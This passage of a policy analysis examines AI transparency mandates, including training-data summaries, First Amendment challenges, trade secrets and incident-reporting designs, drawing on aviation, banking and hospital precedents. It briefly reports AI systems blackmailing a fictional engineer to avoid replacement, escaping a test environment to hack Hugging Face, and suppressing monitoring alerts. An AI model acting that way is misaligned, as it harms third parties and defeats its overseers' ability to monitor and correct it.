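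Discovery later gave the authors internal messages about Meta's use of other pirated libraries. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled that training on their books was fair use, mainly because they had not shown that it harmed the market for those books. The authors wanted to know whether Meta had copied their books, and the paper helped answer that, so the suit was not weaponization. Meta still paid for two years of litigation that would have been harder to start if it had described its data less precisely.

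Eleven days after the authors sued, Meta released Llama 2. In its paper, Meta said only that the training data came from publicly available sources and did not include data from its own products. Meta must have written most of the paper before the lawsuit, so the suit probably did not cause the change. But artists had been suing other AI developers since January, and Meta's lawyers would have known about those suits. Competition is another possible reason. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training that March, it cited competitors and safety.

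The training data summaries published under California's AB 2013 reveal much less than the LLaMA paper did. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, OpenAI's summary divides its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and xAI's summary also names only broad groups. An illustrator who wants to know whether her drawings were used to train a model might learn when the company collected its data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

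Learning that the data include copyrighted material doesn't help her much either. Copyright protects a drawing as soon as someone makes it, so almost any large collection of web pages includes protected work.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch a "specification gap". It compares the goals of data-transparency laws with the information needed to meet them. A description of the data is enough to show whether a developer collected personal information. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on her records needs "membership access", a way to ask whether the dataset contains a particular item. Checking whether the data represent a population fairly takes a large random sample or the whole dataset.

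No current policy requires membership access, according to Shen and colleagues. It would be costly to provide and might reveal how a developer trains its models. The EU offers a compromise in its July 2025 template for training-content summaries, which tells developers of general-purpose models to list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. Such a list would probably include a newspaper's site but not an illustrator's small one.

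Better data may not solve the problem a law is meant to address. A developer can correct for an unrepresentative dataset by giving more weight to underrepresented groups during training, and no current disclosure law covers that step. A summary might therefore make a fair model look biased, or a biased one look fair.

### Three ways to empty a document

A developer can use categories so broad that they fit every company. "Publicly available data", for example, covers both government reports and pirated novels posted online. AB 2013 sets out twelve topics but no standard format, so disclosures are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues note that California's earlier privacy notices also lacked a standard format, and that critics called them "functionally useless".

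Developers can also list every conceivable limitation without saying which ones matter. Suppose a medical model's card contains 40 warnings in alphabetical order, including that the model may be biased, may be out of date and may miscalculate doses for small children. A pediatrician needs the last one, but it is no more prominent than the others, and the developer can still say in court that it disclosed the risk.

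A long document can still be informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. Journalists quickly found the most striking result, a test in which the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Specialists can read a long document on the public's behalf, as long as it contains the important facts and someone cares enough to look for them.

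The third method is redaction. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and gains commercial value from doing so. At an AI company, this could include training data, computing power, testing methods, failed experiments and even the fact that the company is working on a particular capability.

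Even an honest redaction can leave a safety framework useless. Hattingh imagines a new testing procedure that rivals could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, even though readers would need it to judge whether the test is good. A less honest developer could redact an embarrassing passage that is arguably a trade secret, and usually nobody finds out whether the claim is right unless the dispute reaches a court.

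Hattingh was writing about bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, not the laws that followed. California's SB 53 as enacted still lets the developer decide first what to redact, and no official has to review its justifications. The yearly audits in Illinois may add little scrutiny, since Hattingh doubts that an auditor the developer chose would have much interest in questioning its trade secret claims.

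Hattingh recommends that trade secrecy not justify a redaction when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state be able to challenge redactions. The US already has a similar system for hazardous chemicals, where the public can petition for a challenge.

Hattingh also argues for acting early. If states let developers redact any trade secret now, developers may later argue that they were entitled to rely on that permission. The concern comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy. The Court held that publishing those data would take Monsanto's property without compensation, but that the agency could publish data submitted after a new law had withdrawn the promise.

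### How much do developers disclose?

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The gap between companies is more informative. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish a great deal, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers may want to know where the training data came from. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and the effects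 of that use.

The researchers published the 2025 scores in December, a few weeks before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect, so the index can serve as a baseline for both. It measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was true or whether anyone used it.

Voluntary model cards have similar omissions. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. About three-quarters of the cards described the model's training, but only about one in six had a section on limitations, and slightly fewer had one on test results. Many of those developers were probably hobbyists or students, so their omissions are weak evidence about large companies. The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and weekly downloads then rose moderately, so some people do seem to use good documentation.

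Food labels show how a disclosure rule can go unenforced. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues call the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks the "enforcement gap".

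Training data are harder to check than the contents of vitamins. A model can learn from a book without repeating it word for word, so questioning the model can't prove that a developer left the book out of its training data summary. An official would need to see the data or hear from someone inside the company.

### Why candor is risky

Fear of being sued encourages vagueness when vagueness itself is cheap. Let F be the penalty for an inadequate summary and q the chance that the state imposes it. Let L be the cost of losing a copyright case, and r the amount by which a detailed summary raises the chance of losing one. A developer that cares only about money will stay vague whenever

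q × F < r × L

California's general law on unfair competition, the most likely route for enforcing AB 2013, sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Suppose a detailed summary would raise a developer's chance of a $50 million copyright loss by one percentage point, for an expected cost of $500,000. If the chance of enforcement were 10%, the state would have to prove more than 2,000 violations to make disclosure the cheaper choice. A court might count each affected user as a separate violation, but a developer could reasonably bet that it wouldn't.

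The EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A 10% chance of a €15 million fine would cost €1.5 million on average, which is enough to reverse the decision. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a developer may think the chance of any fine is much lower than 10%.

Shen and colleagues also think, though they offer no calculations, that a developer could rationally risk breaking AB 2013, the disclosure law, to avoid far greater liability under copyright or privacy law. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, which could make enforcement more likely.

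Bad publicity can also discourage companies from testing and publishing. Anthropic's blackmail result made headlines around the world, while companies that ran no such test had nothing to report. The headlines did not deter Anthropic, which kept publishing such results, but they might deter a company that cares less about a reputation for safety.

This explanation relies more on incentives than on direct evidence, because developers have other reasons to keep quiet. In its appeal against AB 2013, xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals which data to collect. Protection from lawsuits would not make a developer more open if its real worry was competition.

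### Can a state compel the disclosure at all?

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts apply, and the outcome often depends on which one the court uses.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets a state require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test. The middle test, from *Central Hudson*, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Both tests apply only to commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with selling something. Other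 compelled speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. States rarely succeed in showing this.

The federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, has lately been sorting disclosure laws by what companies must say:

| What companies had to disclose | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed radiation guidelines (2019) | *Zauderer* | Law stands |
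| How social media platforms handle hate speech and misinformation (2024) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| How online services might expose children to harmful content (2024) | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Greenhouse gases from a company's own operations and purchased energy (2026) | Intermediate | Law stands for now |
| Emissions by its suppliers and customers (2026) | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |
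| Financial risks from climate change (2026) | Strict scrutiny | Likely unconstitutional |

In the social media case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, replied that a transparency measure still faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech (extract on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). The court reversed a lower court's refusal to block the law.

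The climate rulings of 9 November 2026 are the closest guide to how the court might treat AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that past emissions are facts a company can measure, whereas a climate-risk report requires predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage. The court thought such a report forced companies to make value-laden judgments on a contested political subject. These rulings were preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can survive without the rest.

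By that reasoning, AB 2013 looks fairly safe, because a developer knows what data it collected. SB 53 is harder to predict. The judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require a company to describe what it already does, and a published safety framework does that. But a developer's assessment of whether its model could help to kill 50 people is an uncertain prediction. The defense would be that SB 53 requires companies to summarize assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, not to answer questions the state wrote.

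Sending the assessment to the state in confidence may not avoid the problem. According to Perault's *AI Model Facts*, the Ninth Circuit held in the case about children that the First Amendment also limits reports that only the government sees.

### xAI's challenge

xAI argued that AB 2013 compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose among models. He was inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements.

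The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, in which Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. He also rejected the vagueness argument at this stage, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the takings claim failed at the same stage because xAI had not identified specific secret datasets or processes.

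Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win on its speech claim. He said evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law goes further than necessary. If developers publish vague summaries and California accepts them, the summaries become evidence that the law achieves little. If California demands more detail, it strengthens the claim that the law is burdensome and exposes trade secrets.

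The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed test when a law provides accurate information about commercial products.

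Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to products. Laws written that way are more likely to survive legal challenges, but they may leave out what matters most. For example, they could ask how many data points are in a training set but not whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Do mandates entrench large companies?

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and in xAI, argues that transparency mandates hurt start-ups most. A company that faces penalties for errors has to pay people to check every statement. A large platform can give this work to its existing legal team, while a start-up may have no lawyer. He says that different rules in each state multiply the work, and that the market becomes more concentrated over time.

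Perault gives no cost figures. Bommasani and colleagues think transparency can improve competition. They recommend thresholds that match the purpose of each rule, and note that consistent rules across states would reduce the burden on developers. They and Perault agree on more than the argument suggests, since a threshold can exempt most start-ups.

No published study appears to have measured what companies spend on complying with the new AI transparency laws. The nearest figure is a 2025 estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who used several language models to estimate the work a draft of New York's RAISE Act would create. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 11% for one with $5 million.

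The added cost may be smaller for frontier developers because, as Hattingh notes, most of them had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A newcomer would have to write one from scratch.

Researchers have measured costs more carefully for other disclosure rules. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required public companies to report on their internal financial controls, but gave those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares more time to comply. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below that line and found that the rule nearly doubled audit fees and reduced the market value of small companies. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some companies invested less and paid out more cash to stay below the line. An exemption can therefore protect small companies but also discourage them from growing.

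Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, also suggests that data regulation can increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites after the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15%, and the vendor market had become 17% more concentrated because sites were more likely to drop small vendors. But the GDPR restricts what companies may do with data, so its effects are probably larger than those of a law that only requires a summary.

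These studies support Perault's argument against AB 2013 more than his argument against SB 53. Few companies that could reach SB 53's revenue threshold would stay below it to avoid a yearly cost of this size. AB 2013 has no size threshold and covers anyone who substantially modifies a model that Californians can use, including by further training. Two founders who adapt a downloaded model for dentists would have to describe its training data, even though they may know only what the original developer published.

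Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet called "AI Model Facts", which only developers of base models would have to publish. It would list the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, company headquarters, links to its terms of service, and perhaps scores on standard tests. The sheet would take little work to write and would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would include nothing about the illustrator's drawings or the risks that safety frameworks are supposed to cover.

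## When do incident reports lead to learning, and when to defensive filing?

Unlike a model card, an incident report can help other people avoid repeating a failure. But they can learn from the failure only if someone notices it, reports it, works out the cause and passes on the lesson.

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

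Legal liability mostly discourages people from noticing and reporting problems. Odwalla decided against testing its juice because the results might look bad, and a developer could avoid monitoring its models for the same reason. Publicity makes companies more reluctant to report, but it's also the fastest way to warn others. A short reporting deadline gets the warning out sooner, but usually before anyone knows the cause.

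If the penalty for not reporting is high and reporting is easy, people may file defensively, reporting far more than is useful to avoid blame for leaving something out.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received about two million voluntary reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

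Suppose a pilot taxis onto a runway without permission and reports it to NASA. At least two analysts read her report, and they may call her for details before removing her name and returning a stamped receipt. If the FAA later finds she broke a rule, the receipt protects her from a fine or suspension, provided she filed within ten days, the mistake was unintentional and she had no violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on her record. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

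NASA's analysts send alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. They also publish a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, so a lesson from one airline reaches the rest.

Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who file reports matters even when reporting is mandatory. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers and pilots to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and generally promised not to punish those who filed them. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from confidentiality, and more reports don't guarantee that anyone learned more.

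ASRS also can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots choose what to report. The system may be hard to copy for AI, partly because pilots have a personal stake in preventing the next crash. Anonymity is also harder to provide. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so removing a developer's name from a report might not conceal its identity the way it can for one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

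### Why banks report too much

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In 1997, the first full year of the current system, they filed about 81,000 suspicious activity reports. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other businesses filed 4.6 million. Some of the growth came from online fraud and from extending the duty to more kinds of business.

The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks that filed about 640,000 of these reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4%. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without telling the bank. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, more than 72% of staff at six law enforcement agencies said they had used bank reports in their investigations. Both findings can be true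 if most investigators find the database useful but most individual reports go unused.

The economist Előd Takáts (2011) explained how higher fines can make such reports less informative, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In simplified form, let p be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, F the fine the bank expects if it fails to report one that is, and c the cost of filing. The bank files whenever

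p × F > c

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $500 and the fine for failing to report laundering is $50,000. The bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If it handles 100 transactions that each have a 20% chance and 1,000 that each have a 0.5% chance, it reports only the first 100, and about 20 of those are laundering.

If the government raises the fine to $500,000, the bank reports all 1,100 transactions, of which about 25 are laundering. Investigators with time to check 100 reports will find about two launderers instead of 20, unless they can tell strong reports from weak ones. At the extreme, a bank that reports every transaction gives investigators no information about where to look.

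Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. But a bank that faced no fine would have little reason to look for laundering. Takáts also assumes that investigators can't easily rank the reports, and better software could weaken that assumption.

US law encourages overreporting in another way. Customers cannot sue a bank over the reports it files, and the reports are secret, so a bank risks little by filing an unnecessary one. But missing a real case can lead to huge penalties. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion for failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored.

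Short deadlines can also produce unnecessary reports. After the EU's privacy law began requiring companies to report many data breaches within 72 hours, the UK regulator received about 500 calls a week. In September 2018 its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that in roughly a third of these calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. Inexperience probably explains some of these calls, since the law had applied for only four months.

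### What patients can't see

Since 2005, US hospitals have been able to send reports of medical errors to specialist organizations that analyze them. Federal law makes this material privileged, so patients generally can't obtain it in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's own medical record.

The US health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organizations, and that 80% of those hospitals thought the feedback had helped prevent future harm. The hospitals were judging a service they had chosen, so this is only modest evidence that the protection made patients safer. The government didn't publish any national data from the reports until 2019.

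Protection can't help if staff don't recognize a problem. In 2012 the inspector general reported that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff hadn't considered most of the missing events reportable.

The main objection to privilege is that it hides facts from injured people. Suppose a nurse gives a man ten times the right dose because two vials look alike. His medical record would show the overdose, but perhaps only the hospital's confidential analysis would show that the same mix-up had happened four times before. His family would need that history to prove the hospital had ignored a known danger.

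Courts have limited the privilege to keep hospitals from hiding mandatory records in confidential files. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal law to withhold an incident report that state rules required it to create.

### The ransomware gang's complaint

In November 2023 a criminal gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat used a disclosure rule against its victim. It said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a California company that makes software for lenders. When MeridianLink didn't pay, the gang filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accusing the company of missing the SEC's four-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack, and posted a screenshot of the form online.

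The gang had misunderstood the rule. Companies didn't have to follow it until 18 December, and the four business days run from when a company decides that an attack is important to investors, not from the attack. MeridianLink said it had found no sign that anyone had reached its main systems. No SEC action against the company over the complaint became public.

This is clear weaponization, since thieves have no interest in informing shareholders. The tactic attracted news coverage but doesn't appear to have led to a penalty, because the SEC had no duty to act on the complaint. A gang could make a more credible threat now that the rule is in force, especially against a company that had missed the deadline.

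The new rule also produced unnecessary filings. Some companies reported attacks under the heading for important ones before deciding whether they were important. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division in charge of company filings, asked companies to use a different heading in such cases, so that investors could tell which attacks were important.

### How the AI rules compare

The AI rules vary most in what counts as an incident:

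| Rule | What triggers a report, and the deadline | Who receives it | Can outsiders get it? | What happens if it is late or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer. 15 days from discovery | State emergency office, which may share it with other agencies | Not through public-records requests; a litigant could demand the developer's copy | Up to $1 million for large developers; amended reports allowed |
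| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same events. 72 hours from reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Officials can withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger people; a litigant could seek the developer's copy | Up to $1 million for large developers, then $3 million |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National authority, which informs the Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets; courts can order disclosure under national law | Penalties vary by country; an incomplete first report is allowed |
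| EU, systemic-risk models | Similar harms, without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As for high-risk systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of revenue |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models replaces "undue delay" with reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days. The code also calls for companies to send updates and a final account of the cause after the first report.

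Defensive filing is most likely under the EU's rules for high-risk systems. Their definition of a reportable incident includes indirect harm, and a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants could count as a breach of fundamental rights. A small company that doesn't know whether its tool caused the harm may file to be safe. Developers covered by the California and New York laws are more likely to report too little, because the definitions there are so narrow that few events could qualify, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

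Broad or vague definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of what companies had to report was still not settled.

California's reports also contain little that others could learn from. SB 53, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to explain the cause or say what they have fixed. Officials can send a report to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government, but this section of the law provides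 no channel for warning other developers.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed such a channel in 2024. Developers would report safety information to officials and to one another, and independent experts would receive the most important details. That is closer to how ASRS spreads lessons, but developers might be less candid if their competitors would read their reports.

The state will instead publish a yearly summary that combines reports and removes companies' names. If only two or three companies report anything, it will be hard to include useful detail without identifying them.

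Nobody outside California's government can yet say how many reports developers have filed. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers and the public submit reports, gives no count. The state's register of agency reports has an entry for the summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which shows none filed so far and the first due on 1 January 2027. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules take effect the same day.

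### The hack that California's law didn't cover

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

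California told reporters that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack hadn't injured anyone, and most of the law's categories require injury or a catastrophe. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those didn't trigger the law either (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

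OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and help developers notice incidents, which is the first step. The definition is still narrow, since a model that escaped but attacked nobody might not count.

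On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, and any profits from the alleged violations.

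If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, companies voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents, and officials learned of the rest only by investigating. That is strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure.

But OpenAI's openness also gave the state material to use against it. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified.

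Bonta has good reason to sue over a real attack, so his suit isn't weaponization. But a rival company's lawyers could still conclude from it that their client should publish less about its models' failures. It's too early to know whether companies are doing so.

Two days after Bonta sued, the governor's office published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A wider definition of an incident would produce more reports for officials to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort them among the choices California still has to make.

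### The case for public reports and strict deadlines

Confidential reporting works for pilots who admit small mistakes, but a frontier developer has far more to hide and is much better able to hide it. Even if its engineers want to report a failure, its executives and lawyers decide whether it counts as an incident. If the report is secret, outsiders can't see whether it was accurate or whether officials acted on it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

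Secret reports can also leave people exposed to a danger that officials already know about. The US Food and Drug Administration let some medical device makers report malfunctions to a database that doctors couldn't see. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database had received 84 reports about surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden one had received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The agency ended the program and released the data in 2019.

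Publicity about one company's violations can improve safety at others. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson estimated that one press release from the US workplace safety agency naming an employer it had fined heavily improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Inspectors had found those violations, so the result shows that publicity deters dangerous behavior, but it doesn't show whether publicity encourages companies to report themselves.

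The case for strict deadlines is strongest when the danger is still spreading. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that timely reporting is essential to keeping authorities informed of ongoing and emerging risks. The flaw OpenAI's agents used was previously unknown, so other organizations running the same software could have been vulnerable until someone warned them. A report on the 15th day, which California would allow, could have come too late for them. A deadline also prevents companies from waiting indefinitely for more facts. The first report may contain mistakes, but companies can correct them later.

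Early reports can also expose a lie. Federal rules required Cruise to report its October 2023 crash within a day. Cruise staff already knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company left this out of its first report and the follow-up ten days later. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Without the deadline, prosecutors might have had no early written account to compare with video of the crash. Regulators extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

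These arguments are most persuasive for events that hurt someone or could soon hurt someone else. They are weaker for near misses, which a company can often keep secret. Aviation treats the two differently. Airlines must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, and the investigators publish what they find, while pilots can report lesser mistakes to NASA in confidence.

By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was an accident, and many of OpenAI's other losses of control were probably near misses. SB 53 didn't require a report of the attack and wouldn't normally require one for a near miss.

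## Which design features does the evidence support?

The table grades nine design features that could make AI transparency mandates harder to weaponize. One is to publish accident reports but keep reports of smaller mistakes confidential, as aviation does. Almost nobody has tested these features on AI, so the grades are based on the best evidence from other fields.

"Tested in a pilot" means that researchers compared cases in a trial of something similar with other cases. "Seen in comparable regimes" means that a similar rule has a track record elsewhere, but nobody has isolated its effect. "Argued from theory" means that the argument for the feature rests on incentives alone. The grades describe the quality of the evidence, so a feature can have a high grade and a small effect.

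| Feature | Illustrative wording | Route it blocks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the output | "A person must verify every citation and quotation in a filing, whatever tools the filer used." | Accusations of secret AI use | Seen in comparable regimes |
| 2. Closed list | "The summary must contain items 1 to 8. This section requires nothing else." | Claims that a disclosure left something out | Tested in a pilot, with small effects |
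| 3. Tiers by size and risk | "Items 6 to 8 apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million last year, or whose system assesses more than 100,000 people a year." | Using fixed costs to hurt small rivals | Seen in comparable regimes |
| 4. Layered access | "The developer must send the full report to the agency. The agency must publish a summary and may give approved researchers access to the rest." | Searching full reports for contradictions | Seen in comparable regimes; researcher access argued from theory |
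| 5. Evidence before follow-up demands | "A person who wants more must state specific facts that suggest an error. Each side may submit four pages, and the agency must decide within 14 days." | Broad demands that cost little to send | Short procedure tested in a pilot alongside other changes; evidence requirement seen in comparable regimes |
| 6. Limited enforcement | "Only the attorney general may sue." Or: "A person whom a violation harmed may sue if the business does not correct it within 30 days of notice. The court may award fees to either side." | Suits brought for a quick payment | Seen in comparable regimes; balanced fees argued from theory |
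| 7. Protected report, open facts | "No party may use an incident report as evidence in a private suit against the company that filed it. The company's logs and messages remain open to discovery." | Turning a candid report against its author | Seen in comparable regimes |
| 8. Shared costs | "A requester who wants more than the listed items must pay half the reasonable cost, unless the judge excuses them because they cannot afford it." | Impositional demands | Argued from theory |
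| 9. Log and review | "The agency must record every demand, its cost and its result. This section expires after five years unless the legislature renews it." | Abuse that nobody counts | Argued from theory |

### What the rule asks for

A rule about AI in documents is harder to abuse if it covers what the document says instead of which tool produced it, because a citation is much easier to check than an accusation of secret AI use. The best evidence comes from document review, where lawyers could test a sample of the documents their software had rejected and so had less reason to argue over how they had trained it. Checking results seems to prevent side disputes, but nobody has measured whether it prevents errors in court filings.

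The burden falls on everyone who files, including people who never use AI. Some duties also have to cover the AI tool itself. For example, a teenager confiding in a chatbot may want to know that it is a machine, and checking its answers would not reveal that.

A closed list of required disclosures protects a developer from the claim that something is missing. California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics but introduces them with "including, but not limited to". According to Shen and colleagues, lobbyists complained that such language was too vague. Legislators had already weakened the duty in committee, from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Under the resulting law, developers have no way to know when their summary is complete.

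The wording of each item matters as much as the length of the list. Shen and colleagues report that more foods listed sesame after US law made it a labelled allergen, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Asking developers whether their training data include copyrighted work encourages the same over-reporting. In its AB 2013 statement, Google says its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", which almost any developer could safely say. Developers would find it harder to give a stock answer if asked for their ten largest sources.

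The employment protocols come closest to a pilot of such a list. They reduced routine motions but did little to reduce disputes over missing evidence. They tested a standard list more than a closed one, because the lawyers could still send ordinary requests afterwards. The way the list was drafted is still worth copying. According to IAALS's *Federal Judicial Center Releases Second Report on Employment Protocols*, lawyers from both sides wrote it together, so each side knew which phrases the other would exploit.

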